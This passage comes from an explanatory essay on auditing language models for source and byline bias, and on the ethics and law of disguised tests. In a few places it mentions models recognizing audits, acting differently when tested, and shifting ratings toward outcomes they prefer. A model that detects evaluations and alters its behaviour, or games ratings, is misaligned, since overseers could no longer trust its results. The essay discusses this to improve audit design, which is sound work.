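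Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, endorses this approach but doubts that it manipulates race or even its elements. Pepinsky thinks it instead changes the conditions under which people encounter race. That objection matters less to an auditor who only wants to know how a model responds to names.

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects more fundamentally that if race is a social category, it partly consists of the history, neighborhoods and unequal opportunities that a matched pair tries to hold constant. Changing an applicant's race while keeping everything else identical then changes more than one isolated trait, because the same school or job can mean something different in a Black person's life than in a white person's. Removing the effect of class from a racial gap may also remove part of what makes the treatment racial. Calling the treatment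 discriminatory also requires a moral judgment about how people should treat members of that category, which a swap can't supply.

The dispute has legal consequences. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann note in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* that social scientists and some Supreme Court justices define disparate treatment, one form of racial discrimination, as an outcome caused by race. *Causal agnosticism about race* recommends withholding judgment on whether race is a cause, because the conditions for inferring this often don't hold.

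On all of these views, a randomized audit shows how the model's answers depend on the name. The views differ on whether the auditor may call this dependence an effect of race, and on whether to subtract the part due to class. An auditor can report the full gap first, then the gap with class held constant, without treating the second as the true racial effect.

### What a byline carries

Changing a byline raises fewer of these problems, because organizations do put their names to texts that others wrote. For example, a joint report on the minimum wage could have appeared under either of two names. But a new byline can easily violate information equivalence, because it changes at least four beliefs. The table shows how an auditor could vary each one while keeping the organization the same.

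| Belief | Minimum-wage example | Two versions under one byline |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How well the source knows the labor market | Written by its economists, or by its events staff |
| Expected position | Unions usually support a raise | It supported the last raise, or opposed it |
| Motive | Employers would have to pay for the raise | Its members already pay more than the new minimum, or less |
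| Plausibility of the attribution | Employers rarely argue for a raise | It has confirmed the text, or hasn't commented |

Comparing the two versions within the same row identifies the effect of that row's detail for that organization, which Loi's measured interactions couldn't do. Combining both versions of all four details gives 16 bylines, and using each with two invented organizations and two texts gives 64 conditions.

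One detail can change more than one of the model's beliefs. If told that an employers' association supported the last raise, the model may infer that its members already pay well, which changes the association's apparent motive as well as its expected position. The auditor should therefore ask the model about the other three beliefs in separate requests before interpreting the ratings.

Some beliefs about a source can't be separated from the kind of source it is. An organization with no interest in wages would hardly be a trade union, much as Kohler-Hausmann argues that some social facts are part of race. An auditor can measure how much a union's stated interests matter, but there may be no separate effect of being a union once expertise, position and motive are all removed.

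Plausibility is easier to isolate. In the minimum-wage example, the argument for the raise scored 0.68 under the union's name and 0.58 under the employers', a gap of 0.10. If the auditor adds a note that the organization has confirmed publishing the text, and the scores become 0.69 and 0.65, the gap shrinks to 0.04, so 0.06 of the original gap depended on the attribution being unconfirmed. Statisticians call the remaining 0.04 a controlled direct effect, meaning the effect of the byline with one intermediate belief held fixed.

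This interpretation assumes that the note affects only beliefs about authenticity, which is much like assuming information equivalence. But the note might also make the organization seem more careful.

An embedded natural experiment could hold all four beliefs constant. An auditor could write in the prompt that an independent researcher wrote the report, that the union and the employers' association both approved it, and that a coin toss decided whose name would appear on the cover. The name then gives no evidence of who wrote the text, what they know or what they want. If the model understands this and still rates the report differently when the name changes, it is responding to the name itself.

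A random choice of byline has to be believable, though. In an experiment on childcare benefits that Dafoe and colleagues describe, a lottery reduced the differences in background beliefs but didn't eliminate them, perhaps because winners and losers inferred different odds. A coin toss with stated odds avoids that problem, but few real reports choose their byline this way, so a model may recognize the test. The result also wouldn't measure how much of the usual gap between sources comes from reasonable inferences.

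### When a source effect is an error

A gap in the coin-toss example would be hard to defend, because the byline carries no information about the text. In most other cases, whether a gap is defensible depends on what the model can check. Loi distinguishes verification, where a reader can inspect the reasoning or evidence directly, from testimony, where the reader must partly rely on the source. A mathematical proof is equally valid under any name, but the believability of an organization's report on its own private survey depends on which organization it is, because the reader can't see the survey.

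For arguments that combine reasoning with claims that depend on trust, as many do, Loi proposes judging the logic and calculations without regard to the source and considering the source only for the claims. A model that did this could give an employers' association and a union the same score for reasoning while assigning different confidence to their employment figures.

Testimony can deserve extra credit when it costs the speaker something. Loi's examples include a tobacco executive who admits health risks and a politician who criticizes their own party. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% belief that a higher minimum wage would cost few jobs. An employers' association would publish that claim with probability 0.20 if it were true and 0.02 if it were false, and a union with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.60. After reading the claim, the reader's belief should be

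under the employers' name = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02) = 91%

under the union's name = 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.60) = 60%

The union's statement is weaker evidence because the union would probably have made it anyway.

Loi sets three conditions for giving a source credit for an admission. The source must have actually made the statement, the statement must go against the source's own interests in a way that bears on its reliability, and the reader must know enough about the circumstances to judge. An admission can also be a sales technique, since conceding a small weakness can make an audience trust the rest of the pitch. Readers should base their expectations of a source on its documented positions, not on stereotypes about its members.

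Doubts about authenticity reduce the credit. Suppose a forged employers' statement would appear with probability 0.10 whether or not the claim was true. The reader's belief then falls from 91% to 0.30 / 0.42, or 71%. With enough forgeries, the belief drops below the union's 60%, but it never drops below the original 50% unless forgers favor false claims. A suspicious attribution is therefore a reason to withhold credit, but not to consider the claim less likely than before or the argument badly reasoned.

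### The case for source-blind judgment

The opposing view, which Loi calls Platonic, is that a model should ignore the source by default. The case for this is clearest in tasks such as marking essays and checking proofs, where the source adds nothing that the model couldn't learn from the work itself. There are also good reasons to apply the view to other tasks.

Anyone can type any byline, and a model usually can't verify it. If models gave extra credit for statements against interest, anyone could gain that credit by putting an opponent's name on their own argument, though this wouldn't work on a source-blind model.

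Source-blind scores are also easier for people to use. An editor who knows that a report comes from an employers' association will already take that into account. If the model has silently lowered its score for the same reason, the source counts twice. Human readers also differ in their prejudices, whereas a widely used model can apply the same mistaken expectation to every author of a certain kind, and most of those authors will never learn why their scores were low.

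Loi replies that ignoring sources discards real evidence, and that fixed rules about when to consider them won't work either, because the penalty for departing from an expected position varies with the circumstances. This is convincing for questions such as whether the employment figures are accurate, but much less so for a score of how well a text argues, because a source-blind score has a clear meaning for the editor.

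Removing the byline doesn't guarantee that the model can't tell who wrote a text. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a name-swap audit would find no bias in a system that deletes names, even if race still influenced it through other details. In the real job applications they studied, removing names and pronouns had little effect on the differences in selection rates between groups. An attribution audit has the same limitation, because a model that ignores bylines may still recognize a union from its prose.

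An auditor who wants a result that both sides would accept can use a text that the model can check completely, such as a short calculation with all its data included. If the model's rating of that calculation changes with the named source, that is an error on either view. A second text could draw the same conclusion from a private survey that only the source has seen. If the rating changes only for the second text, the difference could reflect reasonable caution about testimony or a prejudice that matters only when the evidence is hard to check.

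### Asking three questions instead of one

Loi recommends that audits check whether a model judges the reasoning, the source and the attribution separately. The simplest way is to ask the model about each one, as in this invented extension of the minimum-wage example.

| Question about the argument for the raise | Union | Employers | Source gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strong is this argument? (asked alone) | 0.68 | 0.58 | +0.10 |
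| How sound is the reasoning? | 0.69 | 0.68 | +0.01 |
| How credible is this source on wages? | 0.60 | 0.62 | −0.02 |
| How likely is it that this source wrote the text? | 0.95 | 0.35 | +0.60 |

The model rates the reasoning as almost equally sound under both names and the sources as almost equally credible, but it rates the employers as unlikely to have written the text. That last judgment probably explains the gap of 0.10 in the single rating. A developer could fix this by giving the model a separate place to report suspicious attributions. If the reasoning score had also differed by 0.10, the problem would be more serious, because the byline would have changed the model's judgment of reasoning it could inspect.

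If the auditor asks all three questions in one request, the model can report its doubts about authorship separately and leave them out of the reasoning score. But asking about authorship may create suspicion that the model wouldn't otherwise have had. Separate requests avoid this, although doubts about authorship may then still affect the reasoning score. Running both versions shows whether the gap in the reasoning score shrinks when the model can report those doubts separately.

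A fourth question is how likely the main claim is to be true. It covers cases where considering the source may be legitimate. The auditor can check whether the answer changes with the model's ratings of how credible the source is and how likely it is to have written the text. If the model rates two sources as equally credible and both attributions as genuine, but rates the claim as more likely to be true under one name, its other answers don't explain the difference. Even when they could, they may not have caused it, since models in the experiment with conflicting facts sometimes favored the source they had rated less credible.

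## The ethics and law of disguised tests

A disguised audit works only if its subject doesn't know about it, so the subject can't consent. Researchers who test employers and landlords have spent decades defending this lack of consent. Much of this problem disappears when the subject is a language model, but the audit can still harm or burden other people, such as a politician whose name appears on an invented argument or the staff who handle a company's messages.

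### Deceiving employers

*Revisiting Ethics in Correspondence Testing* (Zschirnt, 2016) reviews the objections to sending employers fictitious applications. The researcher lies to people who haven't consented, uses up their working time and may record them breaking the law. Setting up an applicant's contact details can also involve a false declaration, since Yahoo's terms, for example, required accurate registration information. Online application forms often make applicants confirm that their entries are true.

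Most researchers send each employer only a few applications, but the total can be large. In Kline and colleagues' study of big US companies, employers tried to contact roughly 20,000 applicants who didn't exist. A fictitious applicant can also take an interview slot that would have gone to a real one. Researchers try to prevent this by declining invitations quickly, but the employer may already have turned someone away.

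Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019) also describe a longer-term harm in *Incentivized Resume Rating*. If fictitious résumés differ systematically from real ones, employers may learn to distrust résumés like them, which would hurt real job seekers with similar résumés. The risk grows as the method becomes more popular. They cite a count of 90 résumé studies of labor market discrimination between 2005 and 2016.

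The usual defense is that discrimination does serious harm and that no other method measures it as well, because employers who knew about the test would behave differently. Zschirnt also cites Frank Bovenkerk, who wrote the International Labour Office's manual for these tests and argued that hiring isn't a private matter and that researchers only observe decisions employers would have made anyway. The economists Peter Riach and Judith Rich also argued that deception is already common in the job market. Their argument is weaker, because honest employers receive the fictitious applications too.

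Crabtree and Dhima (2022) argue in *Auditing ethics* that anyone weighing the ethical drawbacks of an audit must also compare its benefits with those of other ways to study discrimination. On this view, a disguised audit is hard to justify if an open survey would answer the same question, but easier to justify if employers would answer the survey only with what they thought they should say.

Ethics committees have disagreed about disguised tests. In the 1990s, a Swedish committee considered two proposals for such studies, and the law professor who assessed them recommended rejecting them because employers risked their reputations and money. Neither went ahead. Norwegian researchers expected the same answer and didn't apply. By 2007, Swedish researchers had published three such studies. *Ethics Audits in Cross-National Research* (2022) reports that one experiment, on how national politicians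 respond to different types of constituents, received three different ethical evaluations in four countries.

Committees that approve these studies usually want the researchers to send few applications, decline interviews promptly and report only aggregate results. It is harder to decide whether to tell employers afterwards. US rules call for telling them where appropriate, but a manager who learns of the study may blame whoever handled the applications. A German team decided to tell nobody, partly for that reason and partly because publicity could spoil later studies.

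Zschirnt's 2016 paper concluded that a careful, responsible correspondence test does not violate research ethics in the social sciences. *Research ethics in correspondence testing* (Zschirnt, 2019) says more cautiously that such a test can meet most of the requirements in social science guidelines.

### A study of websites that alarmed their owners

In 2021, Teixeira, Mayer and Acar, computer scientists at Princeton and Radboud universities, emailed websites to learn how they handled requests under European and Californian privacy law. Some of the messages described the study, but others imitated questions from ordinary users. MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* reports that the messages asked for a reply within 45 days, and that their wording made some recipients fear a lawsuit or an investigation.

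Jeff Kosseff, a professor of cybersecurity law, drew attention to the Princeton study on Twitter. Boing Boing's *Princeton study tricked small websites into thinking they could be sued* (2021) quotes the main criticism, which is that secret shopping has its uses, but the study's questions were confusing enough that many small businesses would have to pay outside lawyers to answer them, without knowing they were in a study.

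Princeton's ethics board had decided that the project wasn't human subjects research, because it examined websites' practices and didn't ask for personal information. That decision left out the people who had to spend time, and perhaps money, reading and answering the emails. Jonathan Mayer, who led the study, apologized. The team stopped sending messages on December 15, told recipients to disregard the earlier ones, and deleted all the responses by the end of the month.

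The law firm Mishcon de Reya suggests in *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests* that the study may also have made it harder for real people to exercise their privacy rights. A website that has received one fake request has more reason to doubt the next, and Kessler and colleagues feared a similar harm to job seekers.

### US law on testers and false accounts

US courts have protected some testers, but the two leading cases don't give researchers a general right to deceive. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester, said that an apartment owner had told her four times that nothing was available while telling white testers about vacancies. The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to tell "any person", because of race, that an available home is unavailable. The US Supreme Court held unanimously that this gave Coleman a right to truthful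 information, so a tester who heard such a lie could sue even if she expected it and never intended to rent. R. Kent Willis, a white tester who had heard the truth, could not sue as a tester. Coleman's claim as a tester also failed, but only because she filed it too late.

The decision rests on the wording of that law. A different part of the Act, on refusing to rent, applies only after a genuine offer. The ruling therefore wouldn't automatically help someone who submitted an invented essay to an AI grader, because there may be no similar law entitling that person to an accurate grade. It would be more relevant to a tester who asked a landlord's chatbot about vacancies and received a false answer because of race.

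Using false accounts in an audit can break a website's terms, which raises the question of whether it is also a crime. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, planned to post fictitious job seekers and jobs on employment websites to check whether the sites' algorithms ranked candidates differently by race or gender. The sites' terms prohibited false information, and the researchers argued that this exposed them to prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the US District Court for the District of Columbia held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under that law. A user would have to get past a barrier such as a password check. The court reasoned that treating a breach of terms as a crime would let every website create its own crimes in terms that few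 people read.

The court didn't decide whether the Constitution protects such research, and it noted that breaking a site's terms might still have civil consequences. The Supreme Court also read the anti-hacking law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). In 2022, the Justice Department said that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites was not enough by itself to justify federal charges.

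Most attribution audits don't need a false account, because the auditor can pay for access under a real name and put the invented byline in the prompt. The auditor should still check the provider's current terms for limits on automated requests, multiple accounts and attempts to get around safeguards. Even if prosecution for breaking them is unlikely, the provider may suspend the account, and a suspension halfway through the audit could leave some bylines with fewer texts than others.

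Protection specifically for AI researchers is new and mostly voluntary. HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with people who look for security flaws, introduced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their own AI systems as authorized. It doesn't bind other companies, so an auditor may want written permission from a provider that hasn't adopted it.

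### Ratings with real consequences

Kessler and colleagues developed a way to study employers without sending them fictitious applicants. They invited employers who recruited at the University of Pennsylvania to rate 40 résumés they knew were hypothetical. In return, each employer received the résumés of 10 real students, chosen to match the preferences those ratings revealed. The task took about half an hour and the matches were the only reward, so employers had a reason to rate carefully.

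The 72 employers showed no clear preference by race or gender on average. But those recruiting for science, engineering and math rated white women and minority men about half a point lower than white men on a 10-point scale. The result for minority men was only marginally significant after correction for analyzing two groups of employers separately. Collecting ratings instead of callbacks also avoids the problems a pass-or-fail threshold can create.

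However, the reward did not depend on preferences about race or gender. Kessler and colleagues did not use them to choose the matches, so an employer who hid such a preference would have received the same students. They suggest that employers may have guessed this, and may also have tried to give more socially acceptable ratings. The employers also did not know everything about the study. The invitation presented it mainly as a new recruiting tool, with research as a secondary purpose, and the researchers limited the share of minority names partly to avoid revealing their interest in race.

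To use this method with a language model, the auditor would need to make a real outcome depend on the model's ratings. For example, the auditor could tell the model that the texts and bylines are invented, but that its ratings will set the scoring rule for a tool that picks the ten real submissions an editor reads first. If the model is trying to help the editor, it has a reason to rate the texts carefully.

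Employers get more useful matches by reporting what they really want, but it is much less clear that a model would respond to this incentive in the same way. It might choose the ratings that lead to the outcome it prefers, much as models in the Donation Bet shifted their estimates toward the better cause. To make the editor's tool fair, for example, a model could give every byline the same rating, whatever effect bylines have on it in ordinary use, and the audit would then measure its view of what the tool should do.

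Extending the reward to the tested attribute, the byline, could also harm real authors, because the scoring rule would have to use whatever preference between sources the model reported, even if it were a prejudice. The editor could agree to read every submission eventually, so that the ratings affected only the order, but this would weaken the incentive. The result still wouldn't show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, because the model would know that it was rating invented material.

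Two other designs avoid false statements without announcing a study. In one, the auditor compares real texts with and without their real bylines. This only omits information, but each text appears under just one name, so the auditor can't measure a source gap on the same text. In the other, the auditor actually holds the coin toss between a union and an employers' association, so everything the prompt says about the report's authorship is true. Both organizations would have to agree to take part, which is probably realistic for only a few texts.

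### Costs that remain with models

Sending requests directly to a model removes most of the burden on employers, because nobody has to read a fictitious résumé. No real applicant loses an interview either. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore describe their study as an audit of systems, not people, with no human subjects. That is reasonable for their study, but other audits can affect people in at least four ways.

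**False statements about real people.** Loi's public logs credit the auditor's arguments to real politicians such as Saskia Esken. A reader who saw one of these prompts out of context could believe that the politician had made the argument, and a future model trained on the logs could learn the same false attribution. Invented sources avoid this risk. If the audit has to name a real person or organization, the auditor can keep to positions the source has publicly taken and label every published example as invented.

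**Privacy in reused conversations.** For OpenAI's deployment simulations, Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. They also excluded business accounts and Temporary Chats, and published only aggregate results. But a user's permission doesn't cover other people whose information appears in the chat, such as a colleague whose report the user pasted in. The auditor can replace the colleague's name before the model reads the report, but distinctive details may still identify the colleague.

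An auditor who submits invented manuscripts to a journal's live screening tool may take up an editor's time, especially if the tool flags something suspicious. The Princeton study suggests asking before starting whether a person will have to respond. Wilson and Mislove planned to protect human readers by stating in every fictitious profile and job posting that it wasn't real. That can work with a ranking algorithm that ignores the statement, but a language model would read it and recognize the test. An auditor could instead arrange for a manager to remove the test cases before staff see them, or ask the company for a separate copy of the service.

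Other researchers need an audit's prompts to check it, but a model trained on those prompts may learn to recognize the next audit. Vohra and Ravikiran released their prompts, code and raw responses, and asked others not to use their question about a request's purpose to train models to distinguish audits from deployment. They cannot enforce this, and a developer could include the material in training data by accident.

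One compromise is to publish the method, the analysis code and half of the templates, and give the other half only to reviewers. The auditor can publish a digital fingerprint of the withheld files (a short code calculated from their contents) to prove later that they haven't changed. The withheld half also provides a way to detect contamination:

change due to publication = change in source gap on public templates − change on withheld templates

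Suppose both halves show a gap of 0.10 at first. If a later model has a gap of 0.02 on the public templates and 0.09 on the withheld ones, the difference in the changes is −0.07. Learning from the published material is a likely explanation, provided the auditor assigned templates to the two halves at random and each half has enough of them. The withheld templates remain useful only if the company running the model doesn't train on the requests it receives, so the auditor should check the terms on data use.

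### Honesty toward models

Deceiving a model could also be bad in itself. Anthropic addresses this issue in the January 2026 version of its constitution, which describes the values and character it wants its Claude models to have. The company says it cares about being honest with Claude but has to balance this against other considerations, for example when testing Claude in artificial scenarios that would be dangerous or infeasible to test for real. Anthropic also hopes that Claude will be able to trust it when it matters, and asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not anyone is testing it.

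This reasoning applies better to testing whether a model would help with an attack than to swapping bylines, because rating a signed argument isn't dangerous. Creating the situation for real may still be infeasible, since an employers' association is unlikely to publish a union's argument for an experiment. But where a true byline or a real coin toss would answer the question, Anthropic's example offers little support for faking either.

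The argument for giving the deception no weight is that nobody has shown that a false byline harms a model. The model loses no working time, and if it keeps no memory of the request, it can't later feel betrayed. Ordinary users also give models misattributed texts, often by mistake. The people whose essays or applications a model judges, however, have a clear interest in knowing whether their names affect the result.

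One argument against disguised tests is that models might have interests that matter morally. If so, an audit of 10,000 requests could involve 10,000 small deceptions. This argument is hard to weigh because there is no agreed way to tell whether a model has such interests or whether a false byline would affect them.

A model that has learned from disguised tests to expect invented scenarios has less reason to believe its developer when a surprising statement is true. The developer may one day need it to believe, for instance, that an emergency is real or that an instruction comes from the company. The model's suspicion could also affect ordinary users. If an employers' association did support a higher minimum wage, the model might treat its report as a test, much as an employer might dismiss a real job seeker whose résumé resembles the fictitious ones researchers send.

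Trust matters most for developers, who train the model and have to communicate with it over many versions. An outside auditor's false byline is closer to the unreliable information models receive every day. But published audits can enter training data, so outside auditors may also make models more suspicious.

A developer could reduce the deception by telling the model in every conversation, real or artificial, that some conversations are tests, as a shop might tell its staff that some customers will be mystery shoppers. The notice would be true, and it would give the model the same reason for suspicion in both settings. It might also change how the model treats users, so the developer would need to measure that effect first. An outside auditor usually can't add the notice to other people's conversations, and adding it only to the audit would make the test easier to recognize.
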